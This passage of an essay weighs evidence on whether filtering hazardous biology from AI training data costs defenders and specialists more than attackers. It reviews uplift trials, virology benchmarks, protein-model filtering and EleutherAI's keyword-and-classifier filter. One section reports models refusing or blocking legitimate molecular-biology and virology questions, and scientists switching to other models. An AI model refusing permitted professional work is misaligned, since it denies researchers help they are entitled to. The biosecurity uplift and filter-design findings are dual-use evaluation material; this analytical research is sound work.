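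The result is from the GPT-4 era and may not hold for today's models, or for physicians with several more years of practice using them. Still, a model that scores 92% can help a physician who scores 74% without more knowledge, as long as the physician listens to its advice.

GPT-4 seems to have been more useful for deciding what to do next. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial that ran from November 2023 to April 2024, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about managing patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. This matters for frontline defenders because many of the physicians in Cosgrove's test recognised anthrax and then mismanaged it. A physician who already suspects the disease can ask a narrow question and get a standard answer, which is more like a support agent's work than a shop owner's.

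Members of the public have much less medical knowledge than any of these clinicians, so if premise 3 is right, they should gain the most. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their usual methods at home. Participants often didn't give the model important details, and some failed to pick out the right condition when the model mentioned it.

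A physician would do better than that, since he knows which symptoms matter, but this advantage is limited when the hazard is unfamiliar. A toxicologist who asks about five breathless patients will automatically mention their pupils. A general physician may mention only the breathing, and the model may then suggest asthma or smoke inhalation.

None of these trials compares generalists with specialists. A proper test of premise 3 would give general physicians and toxicologists the same poisoning cases, with and without a model, but nobody seems to have published one.

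### Students

Students' work with a model and their knowledge afterwards need to be measured separately, because one can improve while the other gets worse. Their work with the model fits premise 3 fairly well. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite an experiment with law-school exams in which AI help greatly improved the weakest students' answers and made the strongest students' answers worse. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* reports that some training and a structured way of working with the model reduced differences between users without lowering average performance. By providing both, a teacher could make up for some of the judgement weaker students lack.

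The results on learning depend on what the AI does for the student. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class in a Harvard physics course. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The researchers had carefully written the tutor's instructions so that it led students through each problem step by step.

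Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics, some of them with GPT-4. Those with a standard chat interface solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but did 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

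This matters to the objection, which is partly concerned with whether students become specialists. A student who uses an unfiltered model to write her coursework on botulinum toxin may hand in better work but know less about the toxin. Filtering would then lower her mark but deprive her of little knowledge. She would lose more if she had a good AI tutor. Support agents seem to have fared better than the Turkish students. When the assistant in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues broke down for a few hours, agents who had used it for some months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely from the start. Agents also saw at once how a customer reacted to each suggestion, whereas a student who copies an answer gets no such feedback until the exam.

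### Which tasks fit the argument

Premise 3 depends on AI helping less skilled people most. This pattern is clearest in work where the training data already contains a good answer and the tool offers it without the user having to ask the right question. The pattern disappears or reverses when users have to choose among many plausible suggestions.

A frontline defender faces both kinds of task in the same emergency. Recognising the hazard is mostly the second kind, unless a background tool raises the alarm. Once he suspects a nerve agent, he has specific questions about antidotes, protective clothing and decontamination, with standard answers that a toxicologist already knows. AI probably helps him more than her on these questions. If so, premise 3 is strongest for treatment and clean-up and weakest for first recognising a case, even though late recognition may do the most damage.

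No study here covers rare, high-stakes cases. The call-centre results on rare problems are the closest, but an agent who gets a tax question wrong can correct the mistake later. When the stakes are high, a frightened physician might follow the model too readily, or ignore it and wait for a human expert. Anthrax is too rare for an ordinary trial, but researchers could run simulated emergencies in which actors play the patients and physicians get no hint about the cause.

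Another difficulty is that the consultants, the shop owners and Goh's physicians all used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and today's models make fewer mistakes. As *q* approaches 1 in the formula, the harm from wrong answers disappears and the gain becomes (1 − *b*) × *a*. Less skilled users then have the most room to improve, and they no longer need to catch many errors. Premise 3 is therefore probably truer now than it was in 2023. But more accurate models don't help users who leave out the important symptom, or who read the right answer and pass over it, as many of Bean's participants did with models that were already right about 95% of the time.

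## Novices given AI for biology tasks

In 2026, two research teams published trials of what people with little or no biology training can do with a model's help. Both teams wanted to know whether AI could bring someone closer to making a dangerous virus, so they set tasks in virology and molecular biology, not diagnosis or treatment. The trials still bear on premise 3 because they compared AI users with people who had only the internet, on subjects close to those a hazard filter removes. AI users did far better on written questions, but they completed the laboratory work about as rarely as the internet-only group.

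### Written and coding tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. The researchers came from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities. Ten of the novices, whose degrees included English, film and psychology, spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between questions with and without access to AI models. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. They got longer coding and design problems, usually one each, and worked either with AI or without it. The AI users had several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Everyone could search the web, and the time limits were generous, with 90 minutes for most of the multiple-choice questions and 13 hours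 for the longest problem.

Across all the tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate (with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and

odds ratio = odds with AI ÷ odds without AI

At 5% accuracy, the odds of a right answer are 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, roughly three and a half times as high. That is still a large gain, though the AI users got most answers wrong.

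On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about virus experiments, novices averaged 0.277 out of 1 with AI and 0.051 without it. Experts without AI averaged 0.222. On a similar test about handling human pathogens, novices scored 0.413 with AI and 0.104 without it, and experts scored 0.310. In molecular biology, experts scored higher than novices with AI, 0.325 to 0.253.

The comparison with experts favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions, while the experts had 15 to 30. The novices' starting score of 0.051 was also not much better than guessing. To get a question right, they had to pick out every true statement from a list, and someone guessing blindly on a list of five would do that about once in 32 tries, a score of 0.031.

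No experts used AI in this trial, so it can't show whether novices gain more than experts do. The novices gained about 0.23 on the virology test. To gain as much, experts would have had to score about 0.45 with AI, which might have been possible.

Other tests of written work have found gains of a similar size. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with a model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, lists ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 in another controlled trial.

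These gains are recent. In a 2024 exercise by the American research institute RAND, 15 teams planned biological attacks, and the plans of teams with a model were not significantly more viable than those of teams without one. OpenAI's test of GPT-4 was also inconclusive. Better models are the most likely cause of the change, but they may not be the only one, because participants, tasks and access to the models varied between these studies.

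### When the model did better alone

Models working alone often outscored novices using models. In molecular biology, models alone scored 0.492, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, models alone scored 0.605 and novices with AI scored 0.422. In the formula from the previous section, *q* was fairly high, but novices lost part of it by asking poor questions or rejecting correct answers. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. About half of the AI users expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models, and people with no biology background had little basis for choosing between them.

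Novices with AI did not always do worse than the models alone. They matched the average model on the pathogen questions and beat even the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, scoring 0.278 against 0.211. The exam result is less secure because a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

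When novices using AI reported being 100% sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. Equally confident novices without AI were right about 35% of the time, so the models did not create the overconfidence and may have reduced it a little. Still, a frontline defender such as a health officer could do a lot of damage by acting with the same misplaced certainty on a model's answer about an unfamiliar pathogen.

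### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether gains like these carry over to physical work. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Of the participants, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Participants worked in four-hour sessions, five days a week, for eight weeks in summer 2025.

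Participants had five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. These tasks model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. For each one, participants got a goal and a fully equipped laboratory, but no written method and no teacher. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and they could try as often as they liked.

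The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 participants without it (6.6%). In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted higher rates, 27% with AI and 12% without it.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes anything from cutting the success rate by about a quarter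 to more than doubling it.

Several smaller results favour the AI users. At growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates could be chance, but it was larger and statistically significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the share of people who completed the step was higher among AI users for 21 of them. The models seem to have helped beginners start tasks more than finish them.

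Hong and colleagues also checked whether previous experience in biology changed the effect of AI, and found no detectable difference. This is weak evidence against a skill gradient, because they could run the check only on the cell-growing task, and 84% of the participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience. The check mostly compared beginners with slightly more experienced beginners, so it can't settle whether a physician gains more than a toxicologist.

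### Unskilled hands or bad advice

The gains may have been small because laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. A written answer can describe how healthy cells look under a microscope, but a beginner may still not recognise them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and Hong and colleagues think demonstrations may convey such skills better than text. AI users also lost some faith in the models between the second and eighth weeks, while people without AI became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

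Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, make a good case that this is only part of the explanation. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reexamined the AI users' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA-assembly task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to work out which pieces of DNA to join and how, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those.

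Of the 77 AI users, 60 requested materials and 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt. Of those 33, 29 also used a suitable method, and 12 succeeded. The success rate for the manual work is therefore 41% among the 29 who could have succeeded. Using the 56 as the denominator lowers it to 21% and makes lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle, but the models had often given wrong advice about the computer part of the task. Some of the people who followed that advice might have failed at the manual work anyway, so 41% is an upper estimate.

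This weakens the contrast between the two trials. If bad answers to a written problem caused much of the failure in the laboratory, then the gap between written and manual work partly reflected which questions models could answer in mid-2025. Better models would then raise success in the laboratory even if novices' manual skills didn't improve.

Tacit knowledge may also be less of an obstacle than people often assume. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) use their own and their SecureBio colleagues' laboratory experience to estimate how long a beginner needs to learn the different skills usually grouped under that name. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, following a whole procedure takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. These estimates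 are not measurements, but the cell-growing results fit them. More than half of the people without AI managed that task within eight weeks with no teacher, far more than the study's researchers had expected.

That high success rate is a reason for caution about a more alarming claim. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model. We can't tell how much of that success is uplift without knowing how many would have succeeded with only the internet.

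### Models since mid-2025

Both trials tested models that are now more than a year old. A member of Hong's team, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that companies released four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running. He proposes repeating such trials about every six months, and says it is unclear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what AI does outside the study. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models, so most of the evidence about newer models is about models working alone.

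Some of the evidence suggests that a repeat of the study would find more uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they give better answers to badly written questions. The second improvement matters especially for novices, who write most of the bad questions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many test questions on dual-use biology no longer distinguish between models, and that recent progress is concentrated in the harder questions.

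But newer models still fail at designing whole experiments. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested models on planning similar to the DNA-assembly task but more open-ended than choosing pieces from a list. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6%. It failed to solve 14 of the 50 problems that required a full laboratory procedure, even with ten attempts at each. The models failed mostly through poor judgement rather than a lack of basic knowledge. For example, they left out controls (comparison samples that show whether an experiment worked). The researchers warn that the answers are convincing enough to mislead the people most likely to rely on them. Those people are presumably beginners, since an experienced biologist would notice a missing control.

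The one later trial with novices adds little. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a written planning task in which ten people used a new model called Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the difference was not statistically significant, and one extreme result affected it. The developers conclude that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial can't establish that because it had no group that used only the internet.

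### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. If so, novice defenders might gain more from AI than novice attackers do. A physician diagnosing five breathless patients is doing something like answering a written question, whereas an attacker eventually has to do physical work to make something. Hazard filtering might therefore take more help from the defenders it is supposed to protect than from attackers.

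The inference is plausible, but neither trial tests it. The nearest thing to a defensive task was the test on human pathogens, where AI users scored about four times as high as the others. Some of its questions concern diagnostic tests and controlling contamination, but these are a laboratory worker's problems, and a health officer would recognise more of them than a general physician would. The questions also came with the relevant facts written out, whereas real evidence is messier and patients forget to mention things to their physicians. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, OpenAI warns that existing tests may miss the failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations that scientists deal with, and gives this as a reason for its new test of everyday laboratory work.

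Physicians also know far more at the start than Zhang's novices did. The residents and attending physicians in Cosgrove's test diagnosed plague correctly only 16.3% of the time. If the odds ratio of 4.16 held for them, AI would raise that to about 45%, a gain of nearly 30 percentage points. But GPT-4 hardly helped the physicians in Goh's trial, whose cases were also on paper, so AI can provide almost no uplift even when a task is entirely written. Plague is probably closer to the novices' situation, because physicians know so little about it, but that is a guess.

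The attacker's side of the inference is weaker than it looks, because an attacker has written problems too. In a simplified case, an attack needs a sound plan and successful laboratory work:

chance of success = chance of a sound plan × chance that the laboratory work succeeds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises an attacker's chance of getting the written part right from 5% to 17% and leaves his chance with the manual part at 10%. His overall chance goes from 0.5% to 1.7%. That is a gain of 1.2 percentage points, far less than the physician's in the plague example, but it makes him more than three times as likely to succeed, even though AI did nothing for the manual part. Whether to compare percentage points or ratios depends on how much harm an attack does and how much a correct diagnosis prevents. In Hong's trial the overall chance did not visibly rise, and one reason may be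 that the models were bad at part of the planning.

Defenders also do manual work, such as putting on protective clothing without contaminating it, washing casualties and inserting a breathing tube while wearing thick gloves. Reading a model's instructions for the first time during an emergency is a poor way to learn these skills. A crew also can't spend 90 minutes on each question, as Zhang's novices could, or eight weeks getting a technique right. For such tasks, the laboratory trial may be the better guide, and it suggests that a model would help a little and a video perhaps more.

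This affects frontline defenders unequally. An emergency physician already knows how to insert a breathing tube and give injections, and mainly has to learn that nerve agent patients need an antidote and that their clothes are dangerous. A model can supply that in a sentence. A volunteer firefighter who has never worn a chemical suit lacks practice as well as knowledge. The physician should therefore gain more from AI than the firefighter, even if neither has studied nerve agents.

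The same reasoning also applies to attackers, which makes the comparison less favourable to defenders. Hong's participants had almost no laboratory experience. Anthropic's policy describes a person with an undergraduate degree in a scientific subject, who may have spent several terms working in a laboratory. Like the physician, this person may lack only knowledge that a written answer can provide. Hong's trial, which found small gains, therefore tested people less skilled than the attacker many developers have in mind, and a biology graduate with good manual skills might gain much more.

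One of Zhang's results also suggests that a defender may not need a model if the right document is at hand. The longest problem, which concerned virus design, was the only one of the eight task sets on which AI did not help. People with AI scored 0.534 and people without it scored 0.582, which is no real difference. The researchers suspect this is because they had given every participant the main scientific paper on the method, so participants only had to interpret it, not find it. The result is weak evidence, since only 15 people attempted the problem and the instructions accidentally left out a required section. If it holds more generally, a fire crew with a good decontamination manual in the truck would lose little when a developer filters decontamination knowledge out of a model, though the crew would still have to recognize when the manual applied.

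## How much specialists gain from AI

In virology, the field with the most evidence, models seem to have useful knowledge that specialists lack, so specialists could notice a filter. Leading models answer practical laboratory questions better than virologists do, even in the virologists' own fields. Nearly all the evidence comes from unfiltered models, so it shows what specialists can gain from AI but only indirectly suggests how much they would lose with a filter.

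### The Virology Capabilities Test

With the help of AI, Zhang's novices beat experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and the team dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search. The remaining 322 questions cover methods with dual-use potential but exclude a small amount of material that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

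For a human comparison, the team gave each virologist questions only from the areas they said they were expert in. The virologists could use the internet, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models for science. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions chosen for them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median expert.

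A score of 22% sounds worse than it is, because the test gives no credit for a partly correct selection. Suppose a question lists five statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. Her chance of getting the whole question right is

0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22

By the same calculation, a model that scores 54% judges about 88% of the statements correctly. That is still clearly better than the virologist, but by much less than the difference in test scores. The questions also cover problems that virologists expect people to get stuck on without experienced help, so they are harder than most problems that come up in a normal week. The official answer to each question is the one a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training text contains the views of the whole field, while each virologist has only her own experience.

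Models have improved since then. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, higher than every expert who had taken the test, according to SecureBio (2026). SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic reported 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. The best open-weight model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* scored 56.4% on the questions without images, compared with 21.1% for experts. Newer models have since come out and probably do at least as well.

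The toxicologist in the earlier example was right 90% of the time on her own and gained only 7 points from AI. Using these scores, suppose instead that a virologist is right 22% of the time and the model 54% of the time, and that she accepts half of its useful corrections and a fifth of its bad ones. She then gains about 19 points, not far below the 23 points that Zhang's novices gained on this test. The acceptance rates are invented, and the virologists had no model to consult, so the real gain could be quite different. But specialists clearly have a lot of room to improve on hard questions in their own field.

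### One subfield away

A virologist's expertise is narrower than her job title suggests. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalls that PhD students whose experiments failed would ask several colleagues, each of whom had spent two to twenty years on variations of one technique. A virologist may know little more than a good biology student about a technique she has never used.

SecureBio's World-Class Biology test covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Biologists with PhDs averaged less than 14% on it, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%. Most of those biologists are presumably specialists, but few of the questions can have been in their own specialties.

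In a test published in April 2026, Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to judge how much Claude Mythos Preview would help someone develop a catastrophic weapon. The median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Only two of the biology experts thought it was as good as consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it the top rating. Several experts independently said it helped most in the areas the user knew least about.

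That remark is some of the most direct support for premise 3, because it concerns specialists using the same model both on subjects they know well and on subjects they know less well. But it is an opinion rather than a measurement, and one of the experts warned that people may overrate the model outside their own field because they can't spot its mistakes there.

Anthropic also ran a trial in which biologists with PhDs, but no expertise in biological weapons or defence, had up to 16 hours to write a procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 mistakes, each of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, and their procedures were significantly better than those of a group that had only the internet. Five runs of the model working alone averaged 4.0. The samples are small, but the biologists'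 training doesn't seem to have added much to what the model could do alone. Zhang's novices often did worse than models working alone, so the biologists had only a modest advantage over beginners on this task.

Both of Anthropic's exercises used attackers' tasks, but a biodefence researcher who has to understand an unfamiliar virus probably has similar gaps in knowledge and would gain from a model for the same reason.

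### Facts, checking and labour

A model can give a specialist facts, help with checking and troubleshooting, and do some of the work. The objection to filtering is strongest for facts. A toxicologist knows the standard treatment for nerve-agent poisoning and can look up details she has forgotten. If the model is filtered, she can paste the missing text into the prompt, as EleutherAI did, because she knows which paper to use, whereas a general physician who has not yet thought of nerve agents would not.

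Troubleshooting help is harder to replace. The reason a cell culture keeps dying may be in a forum post or a footnote, and SecureBio thinks models have put together many such scattered remarks. If a filter removed those remarks from the training data, a virologist could not easily paste the right one into the prompt, because she needed the model's help to find it.

Models are worse at pointing out that a researcher's plan is bad. The experts who tested Mythos Preview complained that it elaborated on flawed assumptions instead of challenging them. It also recommended complicated methods over simple ones and presented guesses as confidently as established steps. A specialist can reject such advice in her own subject, so she may gain more than a novice on these questions, contrary to premise 3.

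The objection is weakest when AI saves specialists labour. Someone who knows everything in fifty papers still has to compare them, write the analysis code and set up the experiment. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote working instructions for a laboratory robot in all ten of their runs. SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and the rebuilt tools recovered 82% of the originals' performance on average. Anthropic's experts said Mythos Preview could compress weeks of reading across several fields into one session. A virologist has this kind of work to give an AI every week, while a physician with one unusual case has hardly any.

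However, most of the work that models do well is routine. In *ABC-Bench*, they did worst on a problem with no published method. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help but still needed human judgement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1, a later model, could not replace rare experts. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the company's report, Anthropic saw gains in speed and breadth over the previous version but no difference in kind. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that this judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts.

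It is unclear how much of this labour a filter would take away. Documentation for a laboratory robot is not hazardous, and a model trained without virology could still write code. The specialist could supply the missing facts and still have the model do most of the labour. But EleutherAI tested this with questions, not with tasks that take an agent hours. In a long task, a model that lacks the background may make a small mistake at every step, and checking every step could take the specialist as long as doing the work herself.

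### When a safeguard refuses a scientist

Working scientists complained about losing help from AI models in 2026. The complaints described here concern refusals and classifier safeguards, not hazard filtering, but they still show what specialists want from a model and what they do when one stops helping.

The most detailed account is *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), by Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick. Their question came from clinical metagenomics, in which a laboratory sequences all the genetic material in a patient's sample to find the cause of an infection. Most of that material is human, so some laboratories add saponin, a soap-like substance that breaks open human cells, and then an enzyme that destroys the cells' DNA. Quick, an expert molecular biologist, asked several models to research why this works best in very salty liquid.

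Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and Quick gave its answer 75%. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, got 85% at their highest effort settings. The comparison cost $4.59, and no answer took longer than 27 minutes. Constantinides and Quick also report that an earlier Opus model behaved erratically, refusing a question about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

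This was one question with one grader, so it does not show how often scientists encounter such refusals. Other evidence suggests the rate varies between models. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards on, the model answered 99% of harmless biology questions correctly, but it also answered about a third of the questions it should have refused.

Refusals seem to fall heavily on specialists. Three of SecureBio's scientists questioned GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours in total. Two of them could not find out how much it knew about their own areas of virology because it refused so often, although it gave strong answers on other subjects. The classifier safeguards were off, so the refusals came from the model itself. Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, writing that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research" because a less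 capable model handled requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

A filter could affect the same people in ways that are harder for them to notice. Constantinides and Quick knew at once that Opus 5.5 had refused, and they had other answers to use. A filtered model might instead give a fluent answer with something missing. Quick would probably notice. He caught several models repeating a claim that the saponin method cannot detect certain viruses, citing a study that had never tested it, an error that a hospital physician reading the same report would probably have missed.

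### Models that learn from proteins and genomes

Some AI models for biology, called *biological foundation models*, learn from protein or genome sequences instead of ordinary text. A protein language model, for example, learns to predict hidden building blocks in a protein. In doing so, it learns which changes a protein is likely to tolerate. That helps with the virologist's earlier question of whether a mutation will make a drug less effective.

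Specialists are the main users of genome and protein models. A general physician or a fire crew has no use for a ranking of mutations, so specialists bear nearly all of the direct loss when developers filter the training data, as some already do. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

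In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published in October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues measured how much performance protein models lose when viral proteins are removed from their training data. They trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on the full data and others on filtered versions. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the entries. The widest removed every viral protein and its close relatives, nearly 5%. They tested how well the models predicted hidden parts of proteins, the effects of mutations, and which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

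Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at viral proteins and barely changed their performance on other proteins. The researchers compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Going from the smallest model to the largest improved agreement for viral proteins by 0.196 with complete training data, but by only 0.071 with filtered data. For non-viral proteins, the filtered models kept about 99% of the improvement. A cancer researcher could therefore use the filtered model and lose almost nothing, while a virologist would lose most of the improvement that comes from using a larger model.

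Some virologists would lose more than others. In the largest model, accuracy in predicting mutations fell most clearly for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. It hardly changed for the family that includes influenza viruses, an obvious pandemic threat. Maiwald and colleagues also found that narrower filters mostly affected the families they removed, at least in the 650-million-parameter model. A developer could therefore spare HIV researchers this loss by leaving retroviruses in the data.

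The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and the type of model they chose is relatively poor at viral proteins even without filtering. They measured the models' predictions, not whether filtering delayed vaccines or prevented attacks. They also found that further training on the removed sequences restored nearly all the lost performance with modest resources. If the model is open-weight, a well-equipped virology laboratory could do this retraining itself, but so could other people with the data and the skill.

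Protein models are a clear exception to the claim that filtering mainly hurts the unskilled. Filtering them would affect physicians only indirectly, for instance if a treatment arrived later because its developers had worse tools. Results from protein models are also weak evidence about chatbots, where specialists and frontline defenders use the same system.

### Losing time or losing ability

Defenders of the objection can reply that specialists can get what a filtered model leaves out from colleagues, journals and laboratory software, and that they worked without AI until recently. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken its test whether they used language models in their work, and all of them said no. Almost all expected that a model that could match their own performance on such problems would make them much more productive. On this view, filtering would slow specialists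 down but would not stop them from doing anything, whereas a physician who fails to recognize a nerve agent can't correct the mistake the next day.

The reply is mostly right about factual questions but less convincing about troubleshooting. The Virology Capabilities Test suggests that one colleague will often be wrong, so a virologist may have to ask several. That is easy for a scientist at a large institute, but someone running a small laboratory may have nobody to ask and could be stuck for weeks.

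Lost time can also matter. If a model would have saved a biodefence team two weeks of reading and coding, doing without it is an inconvenience in an ordinary year but possibly a serious loss at the start of an outbreak. Colleagues are a poor substitute because they will answer a question but rarely have two weeks to spare.

Constantinides and Quick lost very little time, because other companies' models answered the question that Opus 5.5 refused. That workaround depends on what other developers do. If the makers of the leading open-weight models also filtered their training data, a specialist would have to supply the missing material herself or get access to a model trained on it.

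## What filtering removes and what frontline defenders need

A filter harms a physician only if it removes something the model would otherwise have told him. According to premise 4 of the objection, it does, because the discarded text includes what frontline defenders would have needed. Researchers have measured how filters change models' scores on exam questions about dangerous viruses, general biology and, in one study, medicine. Nobody seems to have checked how a filtered model answers when a physician describes a patient with anthrax, so the exam scores have to serve as a proxy.

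### How EleutherAI filtered its data

*Deep Ignorance* gives the most detailed public account of a filter. EleutherAI started from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test with about 1,270 questions on knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what someone making a biological weapon would need. The test's creators also supply 24,453 scientific papers on those subjects and 66,360 on general biology.

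For the keyword screen, which was the first step, a language model read about 15,000 of the hazard-related papers and listed technical terms that seldom occur in ordinary text. It then reviewed the list and kept the terms it judged relevant to biological risk. The team also dropped terms that were too common in the general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. A random sample of 100 includes "virological surveillance", "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies" and "microcephaly", all of which a physician might write in an ordinary report.

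The second step was a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. A language model had labelled some of them, with instructions to count borderline cases as hazardous. The classifier estimated how likely each chunk of a document was to contain hazard-related knowledge. If any chunk exceeded the threshold, the team discarded the whole document.

Discarding so many scientific papers could make a model worse at science in general. For the last stage of training in one version, the team therefore filled the gaps with documents that had failed the keyword screen but passed the classifier. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and encyclopedia articles. The models differed only in their data, so any large difference in their scores probably comes from the filtering.

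The table shows the results for four of these models. Guessing would score 25% on either version of the hazard test.

| Filter | Web documents removed | Last-stage documents removed | Hazard test, options shown | Hazard test, options hidden | General exam (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords, then lenient classifier | 0.9% | 2.0% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% |
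| Keywords only, with strict classifier added in last stage | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords only | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

The keyword screen alone removed roughly 35 million of the approximately 410 million documents in the web text. Most of the removed documents were probably harmless. With the lenient setting, the classifier discarded a document only if it rated some part of it as more likely than not to be hazard-related. It discarded about one in nine of the documents that the keyword screen had flagged.

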